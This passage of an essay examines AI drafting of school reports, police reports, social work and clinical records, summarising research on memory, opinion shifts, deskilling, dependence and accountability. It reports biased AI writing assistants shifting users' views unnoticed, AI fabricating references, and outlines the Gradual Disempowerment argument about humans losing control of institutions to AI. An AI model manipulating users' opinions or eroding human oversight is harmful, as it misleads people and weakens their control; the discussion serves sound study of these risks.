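The usual safeguard is for an officer to check the draft against her memory of the incident, but reading the draft may alter that memory before she finishes checking. If she reads that the man "blocked the doorway", she may soon picture him there.

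Spearing and colleagues tested two ways to prevent this. Some participants looked for errors as they read, and others watched footage from a body-worn camera. The researchers call the safeguards "largely effective" in their journal article and "partial protection" in their conference abstract, *Can Current Safeguards Protect Against Misinformation In an AI-Generated Police-Incident Report?* (2026). Both could be true if the safeguards removed most, but not all, of the harm. Schools could ask teachers to look for errors, but there is no footage of Owen's falling-out in March for them to watch.

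The participants had only read about the incident, and an officer who was there would probably have a firmer memory of it. They also read reports without writing any, so the experiment can't show whether writing one would have protected their memory. The experiment provides good evidence that a wrong draft does harm, but little evidence about the effects of a correct one.

People who sign a document may also forget which parts of it were theirs. In Zindulka, Goller and colleagues' *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people came up with solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and wrote a sentence about each, using a chatbot for some of the ideas and some of the sentences. About a week later, they had to say where each idea and sentence had come from.

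Participants were worst at naming the source of an idea when they had mixed their own work with the AI's. When they had the idea with the AI's help and wrote the sentence alone, their odds of naming the source correctly were 95% lower than when they had done both alone. When the idea was their own and the AI helped with the sentence, the odds were 86% lower.

When the odds of a correct answer fall, the share of correct answers falls by a smaller percentage. Someone who gets 95 out of 100 right when working alone has odds of 19 to 1. Reducing those odds by 95% gives 0.95 to 1, or about 49 right out of 100. Reducing them by 86% gives about 73 right.

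The participants also overestimated how well they had done, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. An officer who had edited a draft could therefore mistakenly, but in good faith, tell a court that "he seemed agitated" was her own observation. She might still understand the incident well, since people can understand an idea after forgetting where it came from. But a court may care a great deal whether she saw the agitation or read about it in the draft.

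### Coming to believe what the AI wrote

A teacher who starts with no firm view of Owen's silence may adopt the view in the draft. The sessions that Bhat and colleagues reanalysed came from the first well-known experiment on this effect, Jakesch and colleagues' *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023). More than 1,500 people wrote a paragraph on whether social media is good for society, some with an AI assistant biased for or against it. According to Waldron's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), those who had the assistant were twice as likely to agree with its position in their paragraph as people who wrote without AI. They were also significantly more likely to agree with that position in a survey afterwards.

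Haste doesn't explain this. People who took five minutes over five sentences, which is plenty of time, still moved toward the assistant's side.

The assistant used an early model, GPT-3, but the effect also appears in newer work. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports two experiments with 2,582 people. The researchers published their plans for both beforehand. Participants' attitudes again moved toward the AI's position, and most participants noticed neither the bias nor its influence on them. The topics included the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, and standardised testing in schools, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported the journal publication in March 2026.

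The researchers also had some people read the same suggestions as ordinary text. This influenced them less than writing with the assistant did, so part of the effect comes from putting the AI's views into one's own writing. The result supports the first step of the argument, that writing shapes what people think, but awkwardly, because it happens even when somebody else supplies the thoughts.

It also suggests that different ways of using AI carry different risks. A teacher who signs a finished draft mostly just reads it, so she may form no view of Owen at all. If an assistant completes her sentences as she writes his report, she may adopt the view expressed in its suggestions and believe that she formed it over the year.

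Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, made no difference. Looking for errors did help the participants in Spearing's experiment, who had read an accurate account the day before and could compare the report with it. There is no such account of what somebody ought to think about the death penalty, and whether Owen is shy or bored can be checked only in part.

None of these experiments involved people writing about someone they knew. A teacher who has taught Owen since September probably has firmer views about him than most people have about social media. The researchers had also biased the AI assistants on purpose, and they surveyed people soon after the writing, so the new opinions may not have lasted. But teachers aren't very sure of some of their judgements about pupils, and a report that calls a boy unconfident could affect where his teacher seats him the next morning.

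### Losing the skill

The losses described so far affect one report at a time, but people who stop doing a task may also get worse at it. The most discussed evidence of this comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. They had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer.

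In late 2021, the clinics introduced AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. From then on, whether the AI was used depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in about the three months before the introduction with those done without it in about the three months after.

Before the clinics had AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients (226 of 795). Afterwards, on days without AI, the rate was 22.4% (145 of 648). That is 60 fewer patients in every thousand, with a plausible range of 16 to 105.

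The patients in the second period were a little younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. Adjusting for age and sex hardly changed the result. But this was a before-and-after comparison, and the clinics also became busier between the two periods. Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme in January 2022, so the clinics had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the doctors may simply have been more tired or had less time. The researchers had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel, which might have shown whether this was the cause.

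The results with AI are a further reason for caution. On days with AI, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, below the 28.4% they had found before the clinics had any AI. The doctors may have become so much worse that the AI couldn't make up the difference, something at the clinics may have lowered detection on all days, or the gap may be chance. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination hardly changed on days without AI.

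Osmani also doubts that doctors with decades of practice could lose a skill in three months. They may instead have formed a habit of waiting for the AI's marker, and could presumably drop that habit.

In a letter under the same title, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) think that doctors who leave spotting growths to AI may turn their attention to other parts of the job, such as exposing more of the bowel wall or deciding what to do about a growth. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it dangerous only if nobody preserves the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues reply that their study was meant to generate hypotheses and that the field now needs rigorous trials.

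A longer study, however, found no decline in doctors' performance when they worked without AI. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses this study, in which Okumura and colleagues followed doctors for three years and more than 4,700 colonoscopies. Doctors who had already been good at finding adenomas got better, even without the AI, and the weaker ones neither improved nor declined. The study took place at one centre, and its team included developers of the AI system.

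Experienced doctors may therefore lose nothing lasting. Trainees are at greater risk because they haven't yet acquired the skill. Chen reports that educators fear "never-skilling", in which students who use AI too early never learn to reason through a case by writing it up.

*Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe* (Talwalkar, 2026) reports on a trial with 104 first-year medical students at Yale. Each student examined an actor playing a patient and wrote a note. Then 47 of them received an AI note on the same encounter and revised their own as they saw fit. Fourth-year students scored both versions without knowing which was which.

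The AI note made little difference to the scores. Only the score for the patient's main complaint fell noticeably, from an average of 69 to 60 out of 100, probably because the AI seldom included how long the symptoms had lasted in that section. Talwalkar suggests that quality stayed about the same because the students had to form their own judgments first. No group started from the AI's note, so the trial can't show that this order matters. But 26 of the 47 students said the AI's note left out important details, which would have been harder to notice if they hadn't just written their own notes.

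### What nobody has tested

No study seems to have tested whether teachers know less about their pupils, or social workers about families, when AI writes the reports, although one social worker in the Ada Lovelace study felt that her records now contained the AI's assessment instead of hers. The evidence for a loss comes from studies of essay writers, doctors and people giving opinions on social media, none of whom were writing about someone they had spent a year with.

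A group of schools could test fairly cheaply whether teachers know their pupils less well when they write reports from AI drafts. Each teacher would write reports for a randomly chosen half of her class from her own notes and the rest from AI drafts. A month later, she would explain from memory what each child finds difficult and why. Colleagues who also taught the children could judge her answers without knowing which reports the AI had drafted.

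The difference might be small in primary schools, where a teacher spends most of the day with the same 30 children and has many other occasions to think about them. It could well be larger in secondary schools. A teacher who sees a class for two hours a week may not think much about a quiet pupil until she has to write his report.

### What drafting by hand is worth

Much of what people write in records is routine, and composing it may teach them nothing. A teacher learns little about Owen by finding another way to say that he attends regularly. Chen blames much of the burden of medical notes on billing, legal and administrative demands, which came on top of the older purposes of helping doctors think and share their thinking with colleagues. AI could presumably write up the billing details without reducing anybody's understanding. Chen also recalls that early critics of writing feared it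 would weaken memory. They may have been right, but few people would give up writing to improve their memory.

Routine sentences are harder to identify in advance. "Owen contributes well in class" looks routine until his teacher starts typing it and remembers that he hasn't put his hand up since Easter. The first step of the argument is therefore too strong if it covers every sentence in a report, and most plausible for sentences that explain or judge.

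Dictation is a better answer, because it saves typing but leaves the thinking to the speaker. Chen describes dictation as one of a series of tools that changed how doctors write, and sees AI as different because doctors can hand over their reasoning to it as well as the documentation.

Even an ambient scribe can make people reason aloud. In the English evaluation, several clinicians began to explain their thinking during the consultation so that the tool would record it. Some felt this made them better at consulting, while others found it disruptive. Owen's teacher couldn't do this freely in front of his parents. If she wondered whether something was wrong at home, she would have to dictate that after they had left.

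Speaking may not do everything that writing does. A writer can see her sentence on the screen and notice that it isn't quite true, while a speaker has usually moved on to the next one. A teacher who dictates to an AI gets another chance to notice when she reads its version of her words, if she leaves time for it.

Finally, people can spend the effort they save on observing. In *AI Scribe in Specialized Rehabilitation*, 66% of the physicians and psychologists reported less fatigue, and users also described more attentive conversations with patients. The social workers and police officers who no longer had to take notes described their conversations the same way. The Usher Institute's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients’ experiences* says that handing over the notes can free doctors for more meaningful conversations and complex tasks, but warns that they may remember less and develop fewer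 skills. A doctor who listens better may learn more from the patient than she would have by writing the note, but no study here has compared the two.

With school reports, AI saves effort at a less useful time. An AI note-taker saves effort during the conversation, so the social worker or doctor can look at the person. A teacher saves effort in June, when most of the school year is over. If she saves ten of her fifteen hours, she can't use them to watch Owen the previous autumn. She could still ask him why he goes quiet, and he might tell her something she would never have thought of while drafting. Ten minutes with each of her 30 pupils would take five of the ten hours.

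## Why reliance on AI drafting grows and is hard to reverse

Owen's teacher can save ten hours on her reports only if she checks the drafts quickly. What she saves on each report is the time she would have spent writing it, minus the time she spends getting a draft and checking it:

saving = writing time − (drafting time + checking time)

Suppose she takes 30 minutes to write a report herself, about average for primary teachers in England. The other figures are invented. She needs 8 minutes to type her notes and get an AI draft, which she can then check in one of three ways.

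| How she checks | Minutes per report | Saved per report | Saved for a class of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skims the draft for glaring errors | 2 | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Compares each line with her notes and mark book | 10 | 12 minutes | 6 hours |
| Thinks through the child's year, then looks for what the draft leaves out | 22 | Nothing | Nothing |

Each extra minute a teacher spends checking each report adds half an hour over the whole class. Thinking back through the year is the method most likely to remind her of the falling-out in March, but it takes as long as writing the reports herself.

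A teacher who controls her own time can decide how much checking to do. But suppose her headteacher hears that AI saves ten hours and sets aside five hours for reports instead of fifteen. Each report now gets ten minutes. Drafting takes eight, which leaves two for checking, though the head never decided that two minutes was enough. *Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) cites evidence that this kind of time pressure affects patent examiners. When a promotion reduces the hours they get for each application, they search less and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less valid on average.

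### Measured and reported savings

*No man’s hand* (Adams, Barter and colleagues, 2024) is an early test of whether AI drafting saves time. In a randomised trial of Axon's Draft One, with 85 patrol officers and 755 reports, the AI made no significant difference to how long officers spent on a report. The result also held in an analysis of 6,084 reports from a full year. Axon has changed Draft One since, so the current version may do better.

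People can evidently come to like and rely on a tool that saves them no time. In *Writing at the speed of hype*, Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed officers after what appears to be the same trial, and 48% of those who had used the AI said it saved them time. Some may have saved time, if others lost as much. The ACLU suggests that correcting AI text is more stimulating than writing from scratch, so it may only feel quicker. Some officers in Hertfordshire also valued their tool, although by Adams's account it added 18.5 minutes to each incident.

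AI note-takers save doctors some time. *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity* (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, April 2026) followed 8,581 clinicians at five American academic health systems, 1,809 of whom got access to an AI note-taker. It compared the change in these adopters' working time with the change in everyone else's, so that a trend affecting both groups wouldn't look like an effect of the tool. For every eight hours of scheduled appointments, adopters spent 13.4 fewer minutes on the electronic record, a fall of about 3%, and 16 fewer minutes writing notes. Their work outside scheduled hours did not change significantly.

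Clinicians who used the note-taker for at least half their visits saved more, about 27 minutes of note-writing, but only a third of adopters used it that often. At four of the five sites, clinicians had opted in, so they may have differed from their colleagues in ways the researchers couldn't measure. Jefferson Health did better on after-hours charting, which fell by up to 16.6% (Bruce, 2026, *Ambient AI cut chart closure time up to 39% at Jefferson Health*), though that is the best result, not the typical one.

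Rotenstein and colleagues suspect that clinicians spend some of the saved time on other work, such as reviewing notes for accuracy and answering patients' messages. In *Impact of an Ambient AI Scribe Among Clinicians and Patients* (Tan and Heng, 2026), observers timed 169 consultations by nine clinicians in Singapore. Documentation took 4.5 minutes per patient with the tool and 5.3 without it, but the total time per patient hardly changed. Clinicians using the tool made eye contact with the patient for 77% of the consultation, up from 70%, so patients probably benefited.

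Teachers have saved a larger share of their time on lesson planning. The Education Endowment Foundation's *ChatGPT in lesson preparation* describes a randomised trial in which teachers who used ChatGPT spent 56.2 minutes a week on planning, compared with 81.5 minutes for the others. According to NFER, which evaluated the trial, teachers typically used the saved time for other planning or teaching tasks, or to reduce their workload. A panel that didn't know which resources involved AI saw no drop in quality. The result may not carry over to reports, because a quiz, for example, is quick to check and a bad question does little harm.

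Across the profession, few teachers seem to go home earlier. YouGov carried out its survey of UK teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology show. About 80% use AI at work, roughly twice as many as a year before, but only 35% said they work fewer hours as a result and 55% said they work the same, according to TechRadar's *Teachers are getting more comfortable using AI*. Kenney (2026), in *AI use 'cuts teacher workload but not hours worked'*, adds that half said AI had cut their workload and one in ten said it had increased it. Workload can fall while hours stay the same if teachers fill the time with jobs they used to leave undone. (The 39% of AI users who said they write pupil reports with it include those who use it only for letters and emails to parents.)

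Tes' *Teachers' use of AI soars* (2026) reports that enthusiasm for AI is fading rapidly, even as more teachers use it. Teachers who keep using AI after losing enthusiasm for it may have come to need it, though the novelty may simply have worn off.

### Nine hours a week in Dumfries and Galloway

The time savings claimed for social work are much larger. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that Keir Starmer said as prime minister that AI could "almost halve" the time social workers spend on paperwork. Dumfries and Galloway Council reports a similar saving.

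Before adopting Magic Notes, the council found that its children and families staff were working nine unpaid hours a week and spending about a third of their time on administration. It considered hiring more administrative workers but could have paid for them only by cutting frontline posts. Stephen Morgan, who directs the service, then saw a demonstration of Magic Notes and piloted it in the adult support and protection team, which had many vacancies. He told the CELCIS webinar that the tool saved that team "up to nine hours a week on average".

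Nine hours a week is a large saving. The adult protection staff would have spent about 15 hours a week on administration if they had 37-hour contracts, and worked the same overtime and did the same share of administration as their colleagues in children's services. Nine hours would be 60% of that. A team far behind on its records might save that much for a while, but few teams are likely to keep up that saving.

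Digital Watch's *AI productivity claims need stronger scrutiny according to Ada Lovelace Institute’s findings* reports that the institute wants researchers to give ranges instead of single headline figures, and organisations to track error rates and service quality as well as time. Once staff have used the tool for a year, the council plans to repeat its study of how they spend their working week. That should give a better figure than the pilot did.

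Morgan's decisions about the saved time matter more than its exact amount. He said from the first day that Magic Notes was not a way to cut costs, and he refused to raise caseloads because his social workers were already too busy. He accepts that they may sometimes spend as long rewriting a draft as they would have spent writing the record. He made the training compulsory but use of the tool optional, and only about 300 of the 1,100 people trained use it regularly. The others presumably still write records without it, so the council could probably cope if it had to stop using it.

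Some other areas, Morgan said, had seen the saved time as an opportunity to give social workers more cases.

### How reliance becomes dependence

A higher caseload makes the tool hard to give up. In an invented example, a social worker has 16 cases, and each takes two and a half hours a week, including an hour of writing, which fills a 40-hour week. An AI note-taker then halves the writing, as it did for some social workers in the Ada Lovelace study.

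| | Cases | Hours per case | Hours per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the tool | 16 | 2.5 | 40 |
| With the tool, same caseload | 16 | 2 | 32 |
| With the tool, higher caseload | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Higher caseload, tool withdrawn | 20 | 2.5 | 50 |

If a council keeps a social worker at 16 cases while she uses an AI drafting tool, and later drops the tool, she goes back to a 40-hour week. If it has raised caseloads to 20, dropping the tool means either 50-hour weeks or hiring one new social worker for every four it already employs. The council would then find it hard to stop using the tool, even if the supplier raised its price or a court objected to AI-drafted records.

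Researchers have documented rising caseloads, though mostly through interviews. Oliver Bruff told the CELCIS webinar that social workers at a council that had adopted AI note-takers to clear its backlog were disappointed, because they were getting through many more cases but still worked long hours and had no better conversations than before. Some junior managers had set weekly quotas for the number of people staff must see now that they had the tool. At another council, which had bought the tool to improve work-life balance, social workers were logging off at five. Parker reports that most interviewees had so far been free to decide how to use the saved time, but one team leader thought higher caseloads might follow. CASCAIDr concludes from the study that anyone who claims the tool saves time should have to say how that time was used.

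Workloads can also rise without anyone ordering it. Doctors who adopted the tool in Rotenstein's study saw about half a patient more each week, although none of the five health systems required them to book extra patients in return for it. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, found an increase of 0.8 visits a week and $3,044 in extra billing per doctor per year. Their data came from one of the same five systems, so the two results aren't independent. One more visit a week wouldn't by itself make the tool hard to give up, but a hospital that comes to count on the extra income to pay for the tool has another reason to keep it.

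The evidence that AI drafting reduces staffing is weaker. Dumfries and Galloway bought software when it couldn't afford administrative workers, and some police forces have turned to AI because they can't find enough officers. Both were covering existing shortages. It is reasonable to fear that managers will go on to cut posts because AI writes the records, but so far this is conjecture.

Records do seem to get longer. *AI scribe use associated with reduced documentation time but longer clinical notes* (Wong, 2026) summarises a study in which AI scribes modestly reduced the time doctors spent on notes, while the notes themselves grew longer. If a paragraph takes no effort to produce, a manager could add another heading to the assessment form without annoying anyone, and after a few years nobody might be able to complete the form without AI in the time available. But this too is conjecture,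 because longer notes don't prove that anyone has started to demand them.

New staff may never learn to write records unaided. In Rotenstein's study, trainee doctors saved 94 minutes of note-writing per eight hours of appointments, far more than anyone else. Only 37 trainees had the tool, so the figure is rough, but if it is even roughly right, the people who save the most time are those who most need the practice. Rotenstein and colleagues say that the effect on trainees' learning is unknown. Whether experienced doctors lose skill is disputed, and nobody has followed either group for long enough to tell. A council can retrain a social worker who is out of practice in a few weeks, but it will take much longer if everyone who could teach the task has retired.

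### When readers use AI as well

Academic peer review is one of the few kinds of evaluation for which someone has estimated how often AI does all the writing. Researchers review one another's papers, usually without pay, and journals and conferences rely on the reviews to decide what to publish. Naito cites an estimate that 21% of the reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, were fully AI-generated. Some of these reviewers may have read the paper and given the model their points, and machine-learning researchers are probably quicker than most people to use AI. Even so, a fifth is a lot when the purpose of a review is to get an expert's own judgement.

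Authors use AI too, and in research that Naito cites, those who adopted language models increased their output of papers by 23.7% to 89.3%, depending on their field and background. Reviewers don't always catch AI's mistakes. About one in twenty papers accepted by two major computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably made up.

Naito expresses the limit on careful review as a simple condition:

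number of documents × review time per document ≤ reviewers' available time

When the left side is larger, reviewers leave some documents unread or read each one less carefully. If the load grows by 30% a year, doubling the reviewers' time postpones the problem by only 2.6 years. Naito presents this as theory, without measurements of real institutions, and applies it to fields where anyone can submit as much as they like. But a class of 30 needs 30 reports however quickly the teacher can write them, so a school is more likely to break the condition by cutting the time for checking or letting the reports get longer.

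Next year's teacher could also use AI to read Owen's report. Suppose his present teacher types three points and a model expands them into 200 words. In September his new teacher receives 30 such reports and asks a model for one line on each child. Each step could change the meaning, and the new teacher would have been better off with the three points. If the first teacher exported her mark book instead of typing any points, the line gives an opinion of Owen that no adult has formed.

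People who read reports themselves complain about long ones, which keeps reports short. If AI does the reading, those complaints would also stop, and reports could grow until a person can no longer get through them without AI. Readers would then depend on it as much as writers do. Again, this is a guess.

An AI model could compare Owen's report with last year's and point out a contradiction that a busy teacher would miss. Naito objects that someone must then verify the AI checker too. This seems too strict, because a checker that catches half the wrong dates is useful even if nobody checks it. But the checker can only compare documents, and it can't ask Owen's teacher about something she never wrote down.

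### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Some researchers think that many small handovers of this kind could eventually leave people with little control over their own societies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. Their argument consists of six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large systems give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
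2. People keep these systems in line partly through deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because the systems can't run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and thought, people lose influence of both kinds, and the systems may drift away from what they want.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
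5. The systems depend on one another, so when one goes wrong it can make others worse.
6. If many of them go wrong together, people could lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps even to keep themselves alive.

Report writing is a good example of how a system depends on human thought. Kulveit and colleagues point out that officials apply even rigid laws with discretion, and that this helps keep states tied to human values. Officials exercise much of that discretion when they write records. The social worker used hers when she put a mother's poor sleep down to ordinary tiredness and left it out of the record. If she accepts an AI draft that lists it as a risk, the mother loses the benefit of that discretion without anyone having decided to take it away.

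But another social worker might use discretion unfairly, excusing a problem in a well-spoken family and writing up the same problem in a poor one. An AI that treated both families alike would be an improvement. The evidence on records shows that a person's judgement can drop out of them, but not that schools or social services then drift away from what people want, which must also be true for the argument to hold.

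The claim about bad rewards has some support. Councils with long backlogs already had reason to value closing cases over having good conversations, and with AI some of them closed more. But that was the managers' choice, and Morgan chose differently. Kulveit and colleagues expect that those who resist the pressure to replace people will eventually lose out to those who don't. This is plausible for companies, which can go bankrupt, but a council that keeps its caseloads down won't lose its residents to the council next door, although it may have trouble defending its budget.

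Evidence from report writing is barely relevant to the last two claims. A false line in a care record can spread from a council to a school and then to a court, but that falls far short of showing that institutions no longer serve people. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and similar scenarios, notes that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. A council can become dependent on AI drafting without any further progress, since today's tools are good enough for the council to raise caseloads. But it would take much more than report writing for that dependence to lead to the disempowerment of humanity.

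### Dependence on calculators and other ordinary tools

A sceptic could reply that all useful technology makes people dependent on it, but that this doesn't mean it controls them. Most schools would struggle to run for a week without their databases, and few accountants could do their work without spreadsheets.

This is a good reply when the tool carries out what a person has already decided. If Owen's teacher dictates every point but can't meet the deadline without AI, she depends on it much as an accountant depends on a spreadsheet, and the reports still contain her views. Kulveit and colleagues make a similar distinction. They write that a calculator does the arithmetic but a person still has to understand when and how to use it, whereas AI can increasingly do both. A teacher who pastes in her mark book and asks for a report hands over both the writing and the decisions about what to say.

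Calculators also differ from AI drafts in that people can depend on them completely without checking their answers. AI drafts need checking, but the caseload that makes the tool indispensable also uses up the time for it. The social worker with 20 cases would need another five hours a week to spend 15 more minutes on each one's records. Dependence on AI drafts can therefore easily lead to loss of control, although the two are different.

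If AI drafts became as reliable as calculators, it would no longer matter that Owen's teacher has no time to check names and dates. She would still need time to decide whether he is quiet or withdrawn, so a school that had cut her report-writing time to five hours would have to restore some of the hours it cut.

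## Who answers for a record that AI drafted

If Owen's school report is wrong, his parents will complain to his teacher because her name is on it. They will do so even if a model wrote the sentence they object to and the headteacher gave her only two minutes to check it.

When teachers wrote their own reports, parents could infer from the teacher's name on a report that she had written the words, could explain them and was liable for them. These usually went together. A teacher who writes "Owen lacks confidence" probably knows why, and it seems fair to hold her liable for a judgement that she made and can defend.

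When a teacher uses AI to draft a record, the model writes the words but she remains liable for them. If she pasted in her mark book and only skimmed the result, she may not be able to explain it.

Long before AI, people signed words that others had written, as ministers do with letters drafted by officials. But if the minister can't explain a letter, the official can. When a model drafts Owen's report and his teacher can't explain a sentence in it, his mother has nobody else to ask. She could ask the model, but it has never met Owen, and the plausible reason it would produce may have nothing to do with how it generated the sentence.

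### Blame without control

When an automated system fails, the person nearest to it may take the blame despite having had little control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for this. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash, and the person who takes the blame similarly protects the system and the organisations behind it. One of Elish's examples is the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. The autopilot disconnected over the Atlantic, and pilots who were used to relying on it suddenly had to fly by hand with unreliable speed readings. The pilots received much of the blame.

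In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias described a different problem, which he called the responsibility gap. We normally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible because they can predict and control what it does. Matthias argued that if the machine learns, nobody may be able to predict or control its behaviour, so nobody can fairly be blamed for it. Elish argues that somebody is often blamed anyway.

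Social workers are fully accountable for their use of AI note-takers, despite a lack of training and guidance, according to Information for Practice's *Social workers fully accountable for use of AI tools* (2026), which summarises a study by the Ada Lovelace Institute. Professional Social Work Magazine, the magazine of the British Association of Social Workers, covered the same study in *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies*. The article reports the institute's warning that social workers could face "professional or legal repercussions" for errors that the tools introduce. It gives no example of an employer disciplining a social worker over an AI draft.

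Much of this fits Elish's description. A social worker usually didn't choose the tool and can't change how it works, and other people decide how long she has to check its drafts. Professional Social Work Magazine mentions a manager who wanted to find out whether AI would let staff make two home visits a day instead of one. A social worker elsewhere said her team talked more often about how much time the tool had saved than about quality.

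But she has more control than the pilots had. She can delete any sentence, and she was in the room when the family spoke. In one case, a colleague didn't proofread a draft properly, and a conversation about somebody's cat ended up on a child's file. It's fair to blame a professional for that. How much blame she deserves depends on whether she could have caught the error with the time and information she had.

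| Error in a care record | Could the social worker catch it? | Who else could prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chat about a cat on a child's file | Yes, by reading the draft | The supplier, with a better model |
| Suicidal thoughts that nobody mentioned | Yes, if she remembers the visit well | The supplier, by checking drafts against transcripts |
| A grandmother's offer left out | Only by thinking back over the visit or reading the transcript | Her manager, by allowing time for it |
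| Women's health problems played down across hundreds of records | Hardly ever, because each record looks reasonable | The supplier or the council, by testing the tool |

Blaming her for the last of these would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system's failure that she had little control over. Blaming her for the omission might do the same if she had only ten minutes for the whole record.

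Matthias's gap, on the other hand, mostly closes. Nobody can predict which draft will be wrong, but a council that has read the research on missed errors knows that some will be, and that its staff won't catch them all. If it buys the tool anyway, it has accepted those errors on behalf of the families, perhaps for good reasons. Several people are then responsible for a bad record, and settling who did what requires evidence, because each can blame another. The supplier can say that the social worker should have checked the draft, and the social worker can say that her manager gave her no time.

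### The draft that Axon doesn't keep

Draft One, Axon's software for writing police reports from body-camera audio, deletes some of the most useful evidence of which words came from the AI and which from the officer. In 2025 EFF examined Axon's manuals and the emails, policies and software settings of police departments that used it, and found that the software doesn't keep the original draft. The officer edits the draft, signs an acknowledgement that she has reviewed it, and copies the text into her report. The draft disappears when she closes the window. The log records that she requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not what she changed.

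Some departments can't list the reports that officers wrote with Draft One. The police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to search for them. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from a few months, but only because each ended with a line disclosing the use of AI.

EFF asks how the software handles a man who says "yeah" throughout a conversation just to show that he is listening. Suppose the final report says he agreed that he took the money. His lawyer can play the recording to show that the report is wrong, but she can't find out whether the AI misread a "yeah" or the officer turned it into a confession. The officer can blame the software, and nobody can check whether that's true. Running the recording through Draft One again wouldn't settle it, because the new draft might differ from the old one.

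An Axon product manager told a roundtable that the company doesn't store the original draft "by design", because it wants to avoid creating "more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for attorneys' offices. A colleague compared Draft One with a word processor, on which officers can rewrite a report without having to save every version. On that view, only the final report has ever needed to be kept.

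The comparison has some force, since nobody demanded officers' rough drafts before AI. But as EFF replies, the officer wrote all of those drafts. With Draft One, Axon's software produces one text and the officer produces another, so for the first time it can be unclear who wrote a sentence. An officer can now say that the software made up a sentence such as "he agreed that he took the money", which she couldn't say when she typed the report herself.

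Axon's worry about disclosure is more reasonable than EFF allows. If departments kept the drafts, defence lawyers could ask an officer about every change she had made, including the mistakes she had correctly removed. This would be tedious for her, and might tempt some officers to leave the AI's text alone. But she could explain a good correction in a sentence, which is what a court should want from her. (When EFF published its findings, California's legislature was considering a bill to make police keep the first draft.)

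The signed acknowledgement is weaker evidence than it looks. Mary Fan's review for Jotwell describes a safeguard in Axon's Draft One that inserts a nonsense detail into the text, which the officer has to find and remove. Removing it shows that the officer looked at the draft, but not that they compared it with their memory of the events. Axon also told the police in Frederick, Colorado, about a bug that had let officers bypass such safeguards at least three times.

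### Police reports in court

Ferguson expects AI-drafted reports to matter most in minor criminal cases. These cases get little further investigation and seldom involve a grand jury, so the officer's account goes almost directly to the prosecutor deciding whether to charge and the judge deciding whether to detain. If the defendant then pleads guilty, the officer remains liable for the report but is never cross-examined, so no one tests whether she can explain it.

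Green (2025) points out in *AI-Generated Police Reports*, a briefing for American prosecutors, that in cases that reach trial, officers often reread their reports to refresh their memory of events months or years earlier. An officer who rereads an AI draft may be refreshing her memory with details she never noticed at the time. The defence can also argue that she isn't the author, and ask which parts she knows first-hand.

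Ferguson also thinks paperwork restrains the police, because an officer who has to write up every arrest has a reason not to make a trivial one. Faster reports would weaken this restraint. The effect is probably small so far, since the randomised trial of Draft One found no significant time saving.

In September 2024 the prosecutors of King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, became the first in the United States to announce publicly that they would not accept police reports written with AI. They had seen an otherwise excellent report that mentioned an officer who wasn't at the scene. In a statement that Green reproduces, they explain that an officer could miss such an error and then swear in court that the report was accurate. If the defence proved her wrong, she would have no way to show that it was "an error of oversight, and not an intentional falsehood".

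That mistake could hurt her for the rest of her career. American prosecutors must give the defence evidence that helps the accused, a duty established by the Brady case, and many keep a "Brady list" of officers whose word they can't rely on. According to Green, prosecutors may have to disclose an officer's error in later cases even if it was an honest one.

EFF worries that a dishonest officer can blame the AI for a lie, and the King County prosecutors worry that an honest officer can't prove that the AI made an error. Storing the AI's first draft would help with both problems, because it would show whether the officer or the software added a false statement, such as the mention of the absent colleague. An honest officer would still be responsible for missing the error, but a witness is in much less trouble for carelessness than for lying.

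Under the refusal, the person who writes a report also has to explain it and is liable for it, but the rule is broad and hard to enforce. It covers any narrative produced with the help of AI, so it seems to rule out even software that tidies an officer's dictated account. Experienced police supervisors couldn't tell AI-assisted reports from ordinary ones, and prosecutors probably can't either, so they have to trust the police to comply.

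### A child protection report in Victoria

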